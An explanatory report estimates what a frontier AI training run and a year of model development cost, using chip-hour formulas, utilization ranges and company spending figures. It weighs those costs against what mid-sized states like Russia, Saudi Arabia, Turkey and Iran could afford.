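# The cost of a frontier AI training run compared with the budgets of mid-sized states

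## What is being compared, and the terms needed

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a long list of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The most capable models at any given time are called the frontier, and only a few companies carry out the largest runs. A frontier run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps a billion. That is less than many weapons programmes cost, yet no mid-sized state has trained a leading model. A mid-sized state here means a country with a substantial army and research base but a budget far below those of the United States and China.

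The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects. According to its report *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a looser category, "notable" models, which includes heavily cited models and those of historical interest. For 2025 it counts 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The chart covers only selected places and leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Iran.

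Governments have a recent reason to care. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

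### Training, inference and the units of computing

Developers first train a language model on text. The computer predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over tens of trillions of fragments, which can take more than a hundred days for leading models. Developers then train the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. The final training run is all the computation in these stages, which produces a released model.

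Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer questions. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but the developer pays for inference as long as anyone uses the model. Training and inference overlap somewhat, because reinforcement learning makes the model produce a great many answers during training. The distinction still matters a good deal for a comparison with state budgets, because the leading developers' computing bills include the cost of serving their customers, and a government that wanted a model for its own ministries and armed forces would need far less inference.

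Both jobs run on AI chips, the best known of which are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. According to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, these chips have an advantage over ordinary processors because they perform very many calculations at once, and most of the arithmetic can be done in parallel. One standard Nvidia cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws as much power as about a hundred American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of such cabinets, with the equipment to power and cool them.

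The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The largest run recorded by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks computing in AI, is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro with enough memory would need about 400,000 years to do the same computation. More recent models may well have taken more FLOP, but the leading American companies no longer publish the details outsiders would need to work this out.

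FLOP count work done. To describe the machines that do the work, analysts use H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines the unit exactly: divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. A seventh-generation Google TPU comes to about 2.3, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The two units connect through simple arithmetic:

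FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. Grok 4's developer used about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At a third of peak speed, that many H100s would take just under six months to perform 5 × 10^26 operations.

Fleets with the same peak rate can differ in the share of it they achieve during training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a share of 15 to 35 per cent for most training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak rate as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. An H100-equivalent count doesn't reflect either difference, so a state that bought chips like the H800 could reach the required total and still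 train more slowly than with H100s.

### Three costs under one name

"The cost of a frontier model" can mean the cost of the final training run, the cost of a year's development, or the price of the computers. The cost of the final run covers the electricity it uses and the computers' depreciation during the run. The cost of development also includes a year of experiments, most of which are discarded. The price of the computers is the full amount paid for them before any training begins.

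The final training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A year of development at one of the largest companies costs on the order of ten billion, since it includes experiments, artificially generated training data and unreleased models; salaries come on top of the computing. The computers cost tens of billions to buy and house. Almost any state would seem able to afford a frontier model if the smallest of these sums is compared with its defence budget, but most would not if the largest is used.

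The final run costs less than the computers mainly because of an accounting choice. An amortized cost includes only the part of the hardware's useful life that the run takes up. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates it from how quickly chips lose value as better ones appear. At the paper's rate of depreciation, hardware bought for $100 is worth about $72 a year later, so the amortized cost of a three-month run on new hardware is roughly $8. The capital cost is the full $100, which the buyer has to pay at the start. Across the models examined in the paper, the capital cost of the hardware was ten to a hundred times the amortized cost.

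Amortization suits a company that will use its chips for years, but it understates the cost to a state that trains one model and then stops, because the other $92 is an asset only if the state has further work for the chips or can sell them. A state can avoid buying chips by renting them from cloud companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. The cloud company then pays the capital cost and recovers it through the rent, but the state depends on a supplier that may be subject to another government's orders.

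### What "frontier-competitive" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and a state's chances depend heavily on which of them it has in mind.

A developer is competitive in size if its training run is as large as the leaders' at the same date. Cottier and colleagues use a similar test when they define frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. Legislators have preferred fixed thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use California's threshold to decide which countries host no frontier developer. These include France and Canada, because the estimated runs of their best-known developers, Mistral and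 Cohere, fall below it. Fixed thresholds are convenient in law but go out of date quickly, because training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run that only just crosses California's threshold is already just a fifth the size of Grok 4's.

A model is competitive in ability if it performs as well as the leaders' models at the same date, whatever the size of its training run. Size and ability are only loosely related. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, which it nearly matched on some tests. A claim that two models are equally able needs to name the test, because a strong model can still be far behind on a particular one. British and American government evaluators gave Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model (one whose parameters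 anyone may download) from the Chinese company Moonshot, 41 exercises in exploiting software flaws. It achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of them, while the most capable closed models, whose developers keep the parameters to themselves, did so on an average of 20.

On the most lenient reading, a developer is competitive if its model is as able as the leading models were some months earlier. Followers have a much better record by this standard. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* places GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber tasks. Z.ai's spending on computing power is modest by the standards of the field. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined.

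A state could be competitive with a delay even if its training runs were far smaller than the leaders'. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. Suppose a state sets out to match today's best model one year from now. It would need only about 35 per cent of the computing that the original took. If the growth of the past few years continues, the leaders' own runs will by then be five times larger, so the state's run would be about one-fourteenth the size of theirs. With a delay of six months, it would be a little over a quarter. Both figures assume that the better methods reach the state, which is doubtful where the leaders keep them secret, and that growth at the frontier continues, though Woodward and Rogoyski note signs that it may be slowing. Even so, the longer the delay a state will accept,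 the smaller its run can be relative to the leaders'.

Whether the delay matters depends on the use. A model that translates documents and drafts replies for a ministry loses little by being a year old. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that in cyber defence, the attacker may have a newer model.

Many national projects aim lower than any of these readings. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, finds that a "usable" national model would cost on the order of ten million dollars, and it explicitly distinguishes such models from frontier ones. South Korea's A.X K1, built with government support by a group of companies led by SK Telecom, was more ambitious. Its main training stage took about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. Grok 4 used about sixty-five times as many H100-equivalents.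 In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 national projects that were training models from scratch below the frontier, more than double the number at the end of 2024. These projects are evidence that governments can get models built, but they provide little information about the cost of competing with the best models.

### The four states and the question

Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Iran are useful to compare because they face different obstacles to building a frontier model. Sanctions and export controls prevent Russia and Iran from openly buying advanced American chips, so it is hard to tell whether they are held back by a shortage of money or of chips. Saudi Arabia is rich, and its state-backed AI company, HUMAIN, plans very large data centres using chips that it buys under US licence. Turkey belongs to NATO and faces no embargo like those on Russia and Iran, but it has a mid-sized budget and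 far less oil income than Saudi Arabia. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the United Arab Emirates but none of these four.

To see whether money alone would be enough, suppose that all four states could buy AI chips at market prices. This is unrealistic for Russia and Iran but fairly close to the truth for Saudi Arabia, as long as Washington keeps granting licences. One more buyer on the scale of a single training run would probably not affect the price much, though a state that tried to equip itself like an entire leading developer might. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and a fleet like the one that trained Grok 4 would be about 0.6 per cent of that. According to Epoch AI, shipments of Google's TPUs added 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

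A state that could buy chips freely would still need electricity, buildings and researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that money can secure all of these. They think the leading laboratories have know-how that is not for sale, and that a country starting with little AI research of its own cannot hire the necessary workforce at national scale. They may be right, but they infer this largely from national programmes that lacked several things at once, so it is impossible to tell which shortage was decisive. Newcomers that had both the money and the chips provide better evidence.

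## The cost of one final training run

The final training run is the smallest of the three costs and the easiest to estimate from outside. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100's peak in the 16-bit format is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and utilization is the share of that peak used for training. The rest goes unused while chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and while engineers restart a run after a fault. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the expression in brackets is the useful work one chip does in an hour. Dividing the FLOP by this amount gives the number of chip-hours, which the last term converts into money.

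### Grok 4 as a worked example

At 35 per cent utilization, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^18 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) an hour. Training Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would therefore take about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $0.8 billion.

Both the utilization and the price are uncertain. Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour, and their range for utilization on the H800 goes down to 15 per cent. The cost of the same run then varies almost fivefold:

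| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 401 million | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $0.84 billion | $1.12 billion | $1.69 billion |
| 15% | 936 million | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.81 billion |

A state's first large run would probably belong in the lower rows, because high utilization comes from engineers who have kept very large clusters running before. Buying the same chips as xAI wouldn't give a state that experience.

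Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million, well below $0.8 billion. The hourly price is about the same ($1.90 to $2.20), so the difference comes from the chip-hours. Epoch AI started from what was known about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. Fitting 5 × 10^26 operations into that time would require 57 per cent utilization in the 16-bit format, far above Denain and Wu's range. Perhaps xAI did part of the work in an 8-bit format, in which the H100's peak is about twice as high. Otherwise the FLOP figure is too high or the hours are too low. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Grok 4 probably cost at least half a billion dollars and quite possibly more.

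Electricity is a small part of this cost. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours and assumes a price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which puts the electricity bill at $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13 per cent of the estimated total. Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran all have cheap energy, but even free electricity would save them no more than that on a single run.

The hourly price has changed considerably since xAI trained Grok 4. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 because demand for AI services grew faster than the supply of chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53. At 35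 per cent utilization, repeating the Grok 4 run would have cost $0.7 billion at the October 2025 price and $1.1 billion at the October 2026 transaction price, even though the chips were a year older.

A state may not be able to rent GPUs for only as long as the run lasts. SemiAnalysis found that most large providers want a contract of at least a year, and in early 2026 it had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s to rent. At $2.74 an hour each, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.4 billion for a full year, although the run needs less than half that time.

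### How the cost grew up to 2024

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the training costs of 45 frontier models. (One version of the full paper covers 41 and finds the same growth rate in cost.) The newest models date from the end of 2023, so the study is out of date, but it remains the most careful account of what makes up the cost. It uses three methods.

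The main method gives the amortized cost of the hardware plus the electricity bill. Cottier and colleagues calculate the hardware part as follows:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation. The value per chip includes a share of the server and the network around it. Calculated this way, the cost of frontier runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive run that had been announced, at $40 million, ahead of Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost, the rest of the servers 29 per cent, the links between servers 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent.

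The second method multiplies chip-hours by the price that cloud companies charged at the time. Costs grew at nearly the same rate by this measure, but the individual figures were about twice as high. One reason is that the largest developers own their chips or negotiate private deals instead of paying public prices. Google pays only what its TPUs cost to make. Another is that cloud prices include a profit and cover expenses that the first method leaves out, such as the building, its maintenance, staff and interest on loans.

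For a state, the higher figure is often the better guide. A state that rents pays for the cloud company's expenses and profit, and one that builds its own data centre has to cover most of the same expenses itself. The gap between the methods varies, however. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's cost both ways and got $490 million each time, probably because $2 an hour was a competitive market price for an H100 in 2025 rather than a list price.

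The third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments and salaries. Cottier and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total, computing hardware for roughly half to two-thirds, and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. The staff figures are based on the companies' published contributor lists and on typical pay at American technology firms, with a median of about $330,000 a year. Much of that pay is in company shares, and excluding them lowers staff costs to between 19 and 33 per cent of the total. A government laboratory has no shares to offer, so it would have to pay more in cash or find good researchers who will accept less.

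These staff shares may be too high for today's developers. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total computing used to develop a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, but Denain and Wu later found that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's development computing in 2024. More computing for experiments would make salaries a smaller share of the total cost. But salaries have probably also risen, and Cottier and colleagues caution against applying their percentages to later models.

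### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues forecast in 2024 that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027, assuming costs grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars that year, but no known run from 2024 clearly did.

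Epoch AI has continued the series by the first method, in 2023 dollars. Some of the better-known models are:

| Model | Developer | Released | FLOP | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $10 million |
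| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million |
| Grok 2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | $30 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million |

Grok 4 cost more than forecast. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year, the largest training run of July 2025 would have cost about $0.3 billion, but they tripled each year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a growth rate of 3.5 times a year for training costs. This is consistent with training compute growing fivefold a year while performance per dollar spent on AI chips rises 49 per cent a year, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

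If costs kept growing from Grok 4's $500 million at either rate, the first billion-dollar run took place in the first half of 2026, several months earlier than forecast. This is likely, but it is unconfirmed because Grok 4 is still the last entry in Epoch AI's cost table and few developers of leading models have disclosed their training compute since early 2025.

Outsiders therefore have to infer the size of most recent runs, using rough methods. Where a developer has hinted at the cost, Epoch AI can use the formula to estimate compute from it. Anthropic's remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" implies between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For other models, Epoch AI estimated the compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list of large runs includes one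 from the four states, a model by the oil company Saudi Aramco that used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and would cost about $18 million by the formula.

For 2026, the most specific public figure is one commentator's estimate that the largest model would take 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train, 2.6 times as much as Grok 4. The commentator had no inside information and assumed that a leading company could plausibly set aside 200,000 H100s for three months, running in the 8-bit format at 40 per cent utilization. That comes to about 450 million chip-hours, which cost $0.9 billion at $2 an hour and $1.2 billion at the October 2026 price of $2.74. In the 16-bit format at 35 per cent utilization, the same training run would take over a billion chip-hours and cost $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which would add to the cost.

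H100 prices may remain a reasonable guide to the cost of a 2026 run, even though developers now have faster chips. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s can still offer the best value for training, which is one reason their rental price has held up.

### Why some later models took less computing

The largest run doesn't always produce the best model. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, at a very large scale. It very likely used less computing power to train the successor, GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks.

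For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days (probably from May to September 2024) and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and $0.4 billion. If the three inputs vary independently, there is about an 80 per cent chance that the cost was between $0.2 billion and $0.75 billion.

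Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a shift from pre-training, the long first stage on text, to post-training, everything after it, including reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to teach models to reason step by step during post-training, which let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training using the new methods matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind of post-training. These figures are meant only to show the scale of the saving, which varies by test.

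OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models need longer experiments and more training tasks, and Anthropic's models were already ahead in programming. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI would have had to divert those chips from customers and experiments for months.

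A state that wanted a good model, whatever the size of the run, could have spent much less than xAI did on Grok 4. But it would have needed to know the methods, which OpenAI learned through experiments. OpenAI's total computing for research and development probably rose in the year of GPT-5, even as the final run shrank. Grok 4's run was the largest on record, yet testers didn't find the model markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he said. A rich state without an experienced laboratory would be in much the same position, with less expertise than xAI had.

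Epoch AI expected the savings to be temporary. Spending on post-training was growing so fast that it would soon match spending on pre-training, and any further growth would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more computing to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

### What reinforcement learning does to the sum

The shift to reinforcement learning also makes each operation more expensive. In pre-training, a chip processes many fragments of text at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write attempts at a task, often tens of thousands of words long, one fragment at a time. For each fragment, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle while it does.

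Denain and Wu put utilization in reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 per cent in one place and 1 to 10 per cent in another, against 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. The difference between their two ranges for reinforcement learning shows how little outsiders know about its utilization. If a tenth of Grok 4's FLOP went into reinforcement learning at a round 10 per cent utilization, and the rest ran at 35 per cent, the total would rise from 400 million to 500 million chip-hours, and the cost at $2 an hour from $0.8 billion to $1.0 billion. If half of the FLOP went into reinforcement learning, the run would take 900 million chip-hours and cost $1.8 billion.

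The actual split between pre-training and reinforcement learning for Grok 4 isn't public. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. Two runs with the same FLOP can differ in cost by a factor of two or more, but legal thresholds that count only FLOP would treat them as equal. Newer machines narrow the difference, because a cabinet of 72 closely linked chips can hold a large model in its shared memory and generate text more efficiently. Older H100s come in servers of eight, so a state that could get only older chips would lose more on reinforcement learning than on pre-training.

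### A range for each year

The ranges below show the cost of the largest final training run of each year. Each run is assigned to the year when most of its computing took place. The ranges leave out the cost of experiments, salaries and buying the computers.

| Year | Largest final run | Cost | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4.5 | $0.2–0.75 billion | Estimate from chips, days and price |
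| 2025 | Grok 4 | $0.5–1.2 billion | Estimate from disclosed hints about the run |
| 2026 | Undisclosed | $0.6–2.9 billion | Estimate from inferred compute |
| 2027 | Not yet known | $1.7–6 billion | Projection |

For 2025, the lower figure is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the upper figure is the formula's result at 35 per cent utilization and $3 an hour. The cost could exceed the upper figure if reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the run.

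The range for 2026 is wide because analysts disagree about whether anyone trained a much larger model. Josh You told Transformer in late 2025 that he expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. If he was right, the largest run of 2026 may have been about the size of Grok 4, and Epoch AI's figure of 246 million chip-hours would have cost about $0.6 billion at the March 2026 price. The upper figure is based on the commentator's 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in the 16-bit format, at the October price.

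The figures for 2027 come from extending past growth to the middle of that year. Cottier and colleagues' trend, starting from GPT-4, gives $1.7 billion. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million, growth of 3.5 times a year for two years gives about $6 billion, or almost $10 billion if Grok 4 cost $800 million. The commentator's figure for 2027 is 6 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost about $4 billion at $2 per H100-hour in the 8-bit format and somewhat less on newer chips.

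Growth could slow after that. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and developers may soon gain little by extending them further. To keep up the pace, they would then have to use more chips at once, which would raise the number of chips a state needs to start a run.

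## What a frontier developer spends in a year

A developer that spends half a billion dollars on a final training run has usually spent several billion more on deciding what to run. A state that budgets only for the final run therefore leaves out most of the cost. In 2024, final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on development computing, and the shares at two much smaller Chinese companies were roughly similar.

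### How much of the computing goes to final runs

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing between final training runs and everything else. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost. Denain and Wu compared the two amounts for each company and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

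A company pays for a model's computing some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu assumed a lag of one quarter. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar 2025, and shifted Z.ai's dates in the same way. They then estimated the cost of each final training run with the formula used above for Grok 4. Because utilization and chip prices are uncertain, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values.

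| Company | Period of spending | Development compute | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2 per cent, but that is too low, because the development spending still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending also puts MiniMax's research computing at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, almost the same amount that Denain and Wu count for twelve months. If the nine-month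 figure is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year and the share for final runs was lower than 22.6 per cent.

Z.ai's $216 million covers only computing bought from outside suppliers. The company also owns some hardware, and including its cost, which is not public, would lower the share a little.

All three shares are shares of spending, which is the right measure for a budget. Shares of operations would differ, because chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Three companies are too few to tell whether followers can skip much of the experimenting, but each of the three spent less than a quarter of its development computing budget on final runs.

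### What the rest of the money buys

Much of the spending goes on experiments at several scales. A developer with a new idea, say a different way of mixing the training data, can't afford to test it on a full-sized model, so it trains a small model with the change and another without it. It then repeats the comparison at larger sizes, because many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one.

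Small tests can together cost more than the final training run. Suppose a developer tries 200 ideas at a thousandth of the size of the final run, then the best 40 at a hundredth and the best 10 at a tenth. The three rounds cost 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 times as much as the final run, or 1.6 times in total. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other development computing as on its final runs.

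Developers also pay for synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. An existing model might produce many solutions to a set of mathematics problems, and software would keep only the correct ones. Developers also spend money on complete models that they never release, either because the models were disappointing or because their only purpose was to help build another model. Some spending produces nothing useful. Denain and Wu mention failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, during which the company still pays for the chips.

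A state could try to save money by running fewer experiments, but it would risk its final run on methods it had not tested at scale.

### Yearly computing bills at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best figures on yearly spending are for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing and so receive bills for it. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips, and outsiders can only guess what share of those chips the laboratories use.

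| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion committed | $18.8 billion in nine months |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) collects. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's $16.3 billion for 2025 would rent 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. This is close to the 1.74 million it estimated from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed, which supports the spending figure. The two estimates for 2024 are further apart, at about 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 is roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

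Anthropic made a securities filing in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It showed $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). An amended filing in November added the third quarter, when the expense was $9.9 billion, more than in the previous two quarters together (Sacra, *Anthropic*). The filing also supports the press figure for 2025, since it shows $4.4 billion for the first nine months of that year, which leaves a plausible $2.4 billion for the last three.

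Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, if a state took two years to approve a budget, OpenAI's spending would grow ninefold in that time and Anthropic's sixteenfold.

Anthropic's latest bill is partly the result of buying computing in a hurry. According to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. A state starting from nothing would probably pay the short-term price for at least some of its computing, and so get less for its money than an established developer.

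Anthropic's and OpenAI's bills cover slightly different things. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the computing. Until 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI did not pay for the computing in the same way. Epoch AI thinks the choice of accounting could change its estimates of the companies' computing by 10 to 25 per cent. Anthropic may also pay less for each unit of computing, because much of its capacity consists of chips that Amazon and Google design. In 2025 Anthropic spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI, yet OpenAI believed that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much electrical capacity as it did by the end of the year. Fast growth late in the year could also explain part of the difference between those two ratios.

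### Development and service to customers

A large part of these bills pays for inference for customers and has nothing to do with making models.

In 2024, OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for development, nearly three-quarters of its $6.8 billion computing total. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its computing spending about evenly between development and inference in 2025, with roughly $8 billion for each. That is the latest year with any figures on the split.

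OpenAI's leaked accounts point to a larger share for development. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, breaks down the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid to Microsoft in 2025: $10.6 billion for research and development, $6.1 billion for serving customers and $0.5 billion for sales and marketing. Excluding sales and marketing, development took 64 per cent. The payments probably cover more than computing, because they exceed OpenAI's reported cloud bill for the year even though OpenAI also rented from other companies. A fair estimate of OpenAI's spending on development computing in 2025 is $8 billion to $11 billion.

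The newest figures for Anthropic are for the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion in computing spending went on serving customers, by the filing's estimate, down from about 40 per cent in 2025. Sales grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the company expanded its research computing faster still. If all the computing that did not serve customers was for development, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on it in six months.

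For 2025, Epoch AI's breakdown also covers costs other than computing, and includes the two Chinese companies:

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, with other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (under staff) | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

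The Chinese figures come from the companies' share-listing documents. The Anthropic column is less reliable because Epoch AI pieced it together from press reports of the company's internal projections in December 2025, but its two computing items add up to $6.8 billion, the same as Anthropic's reported cloud bill.

### A state that serves no public

Without customers, Anthropic's expenses in 2025 would have been $7.0 billion instead of $9.7 billion, a saving of 28 per cent. OpenAI spent about $34 billion that year, of which TechSpot reports that $19.2 billion was for research and development. Spending only on research and development would have cut OpenAI's total by 44 per cent. A state that did the same without serving customers would save a good deal, but it would still need billions of dollars a year and would have no revenue to offset them.

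Z.ai is perhaps the closest example of a developer with no public users. In the first half of 2025, it spent $9 million on inference for its customers, less than 5 per cent of its computing costs. Running a model for ministries and armed forces might add a similarly small amount, unless the state gave it to every official and soldier for long tasks.

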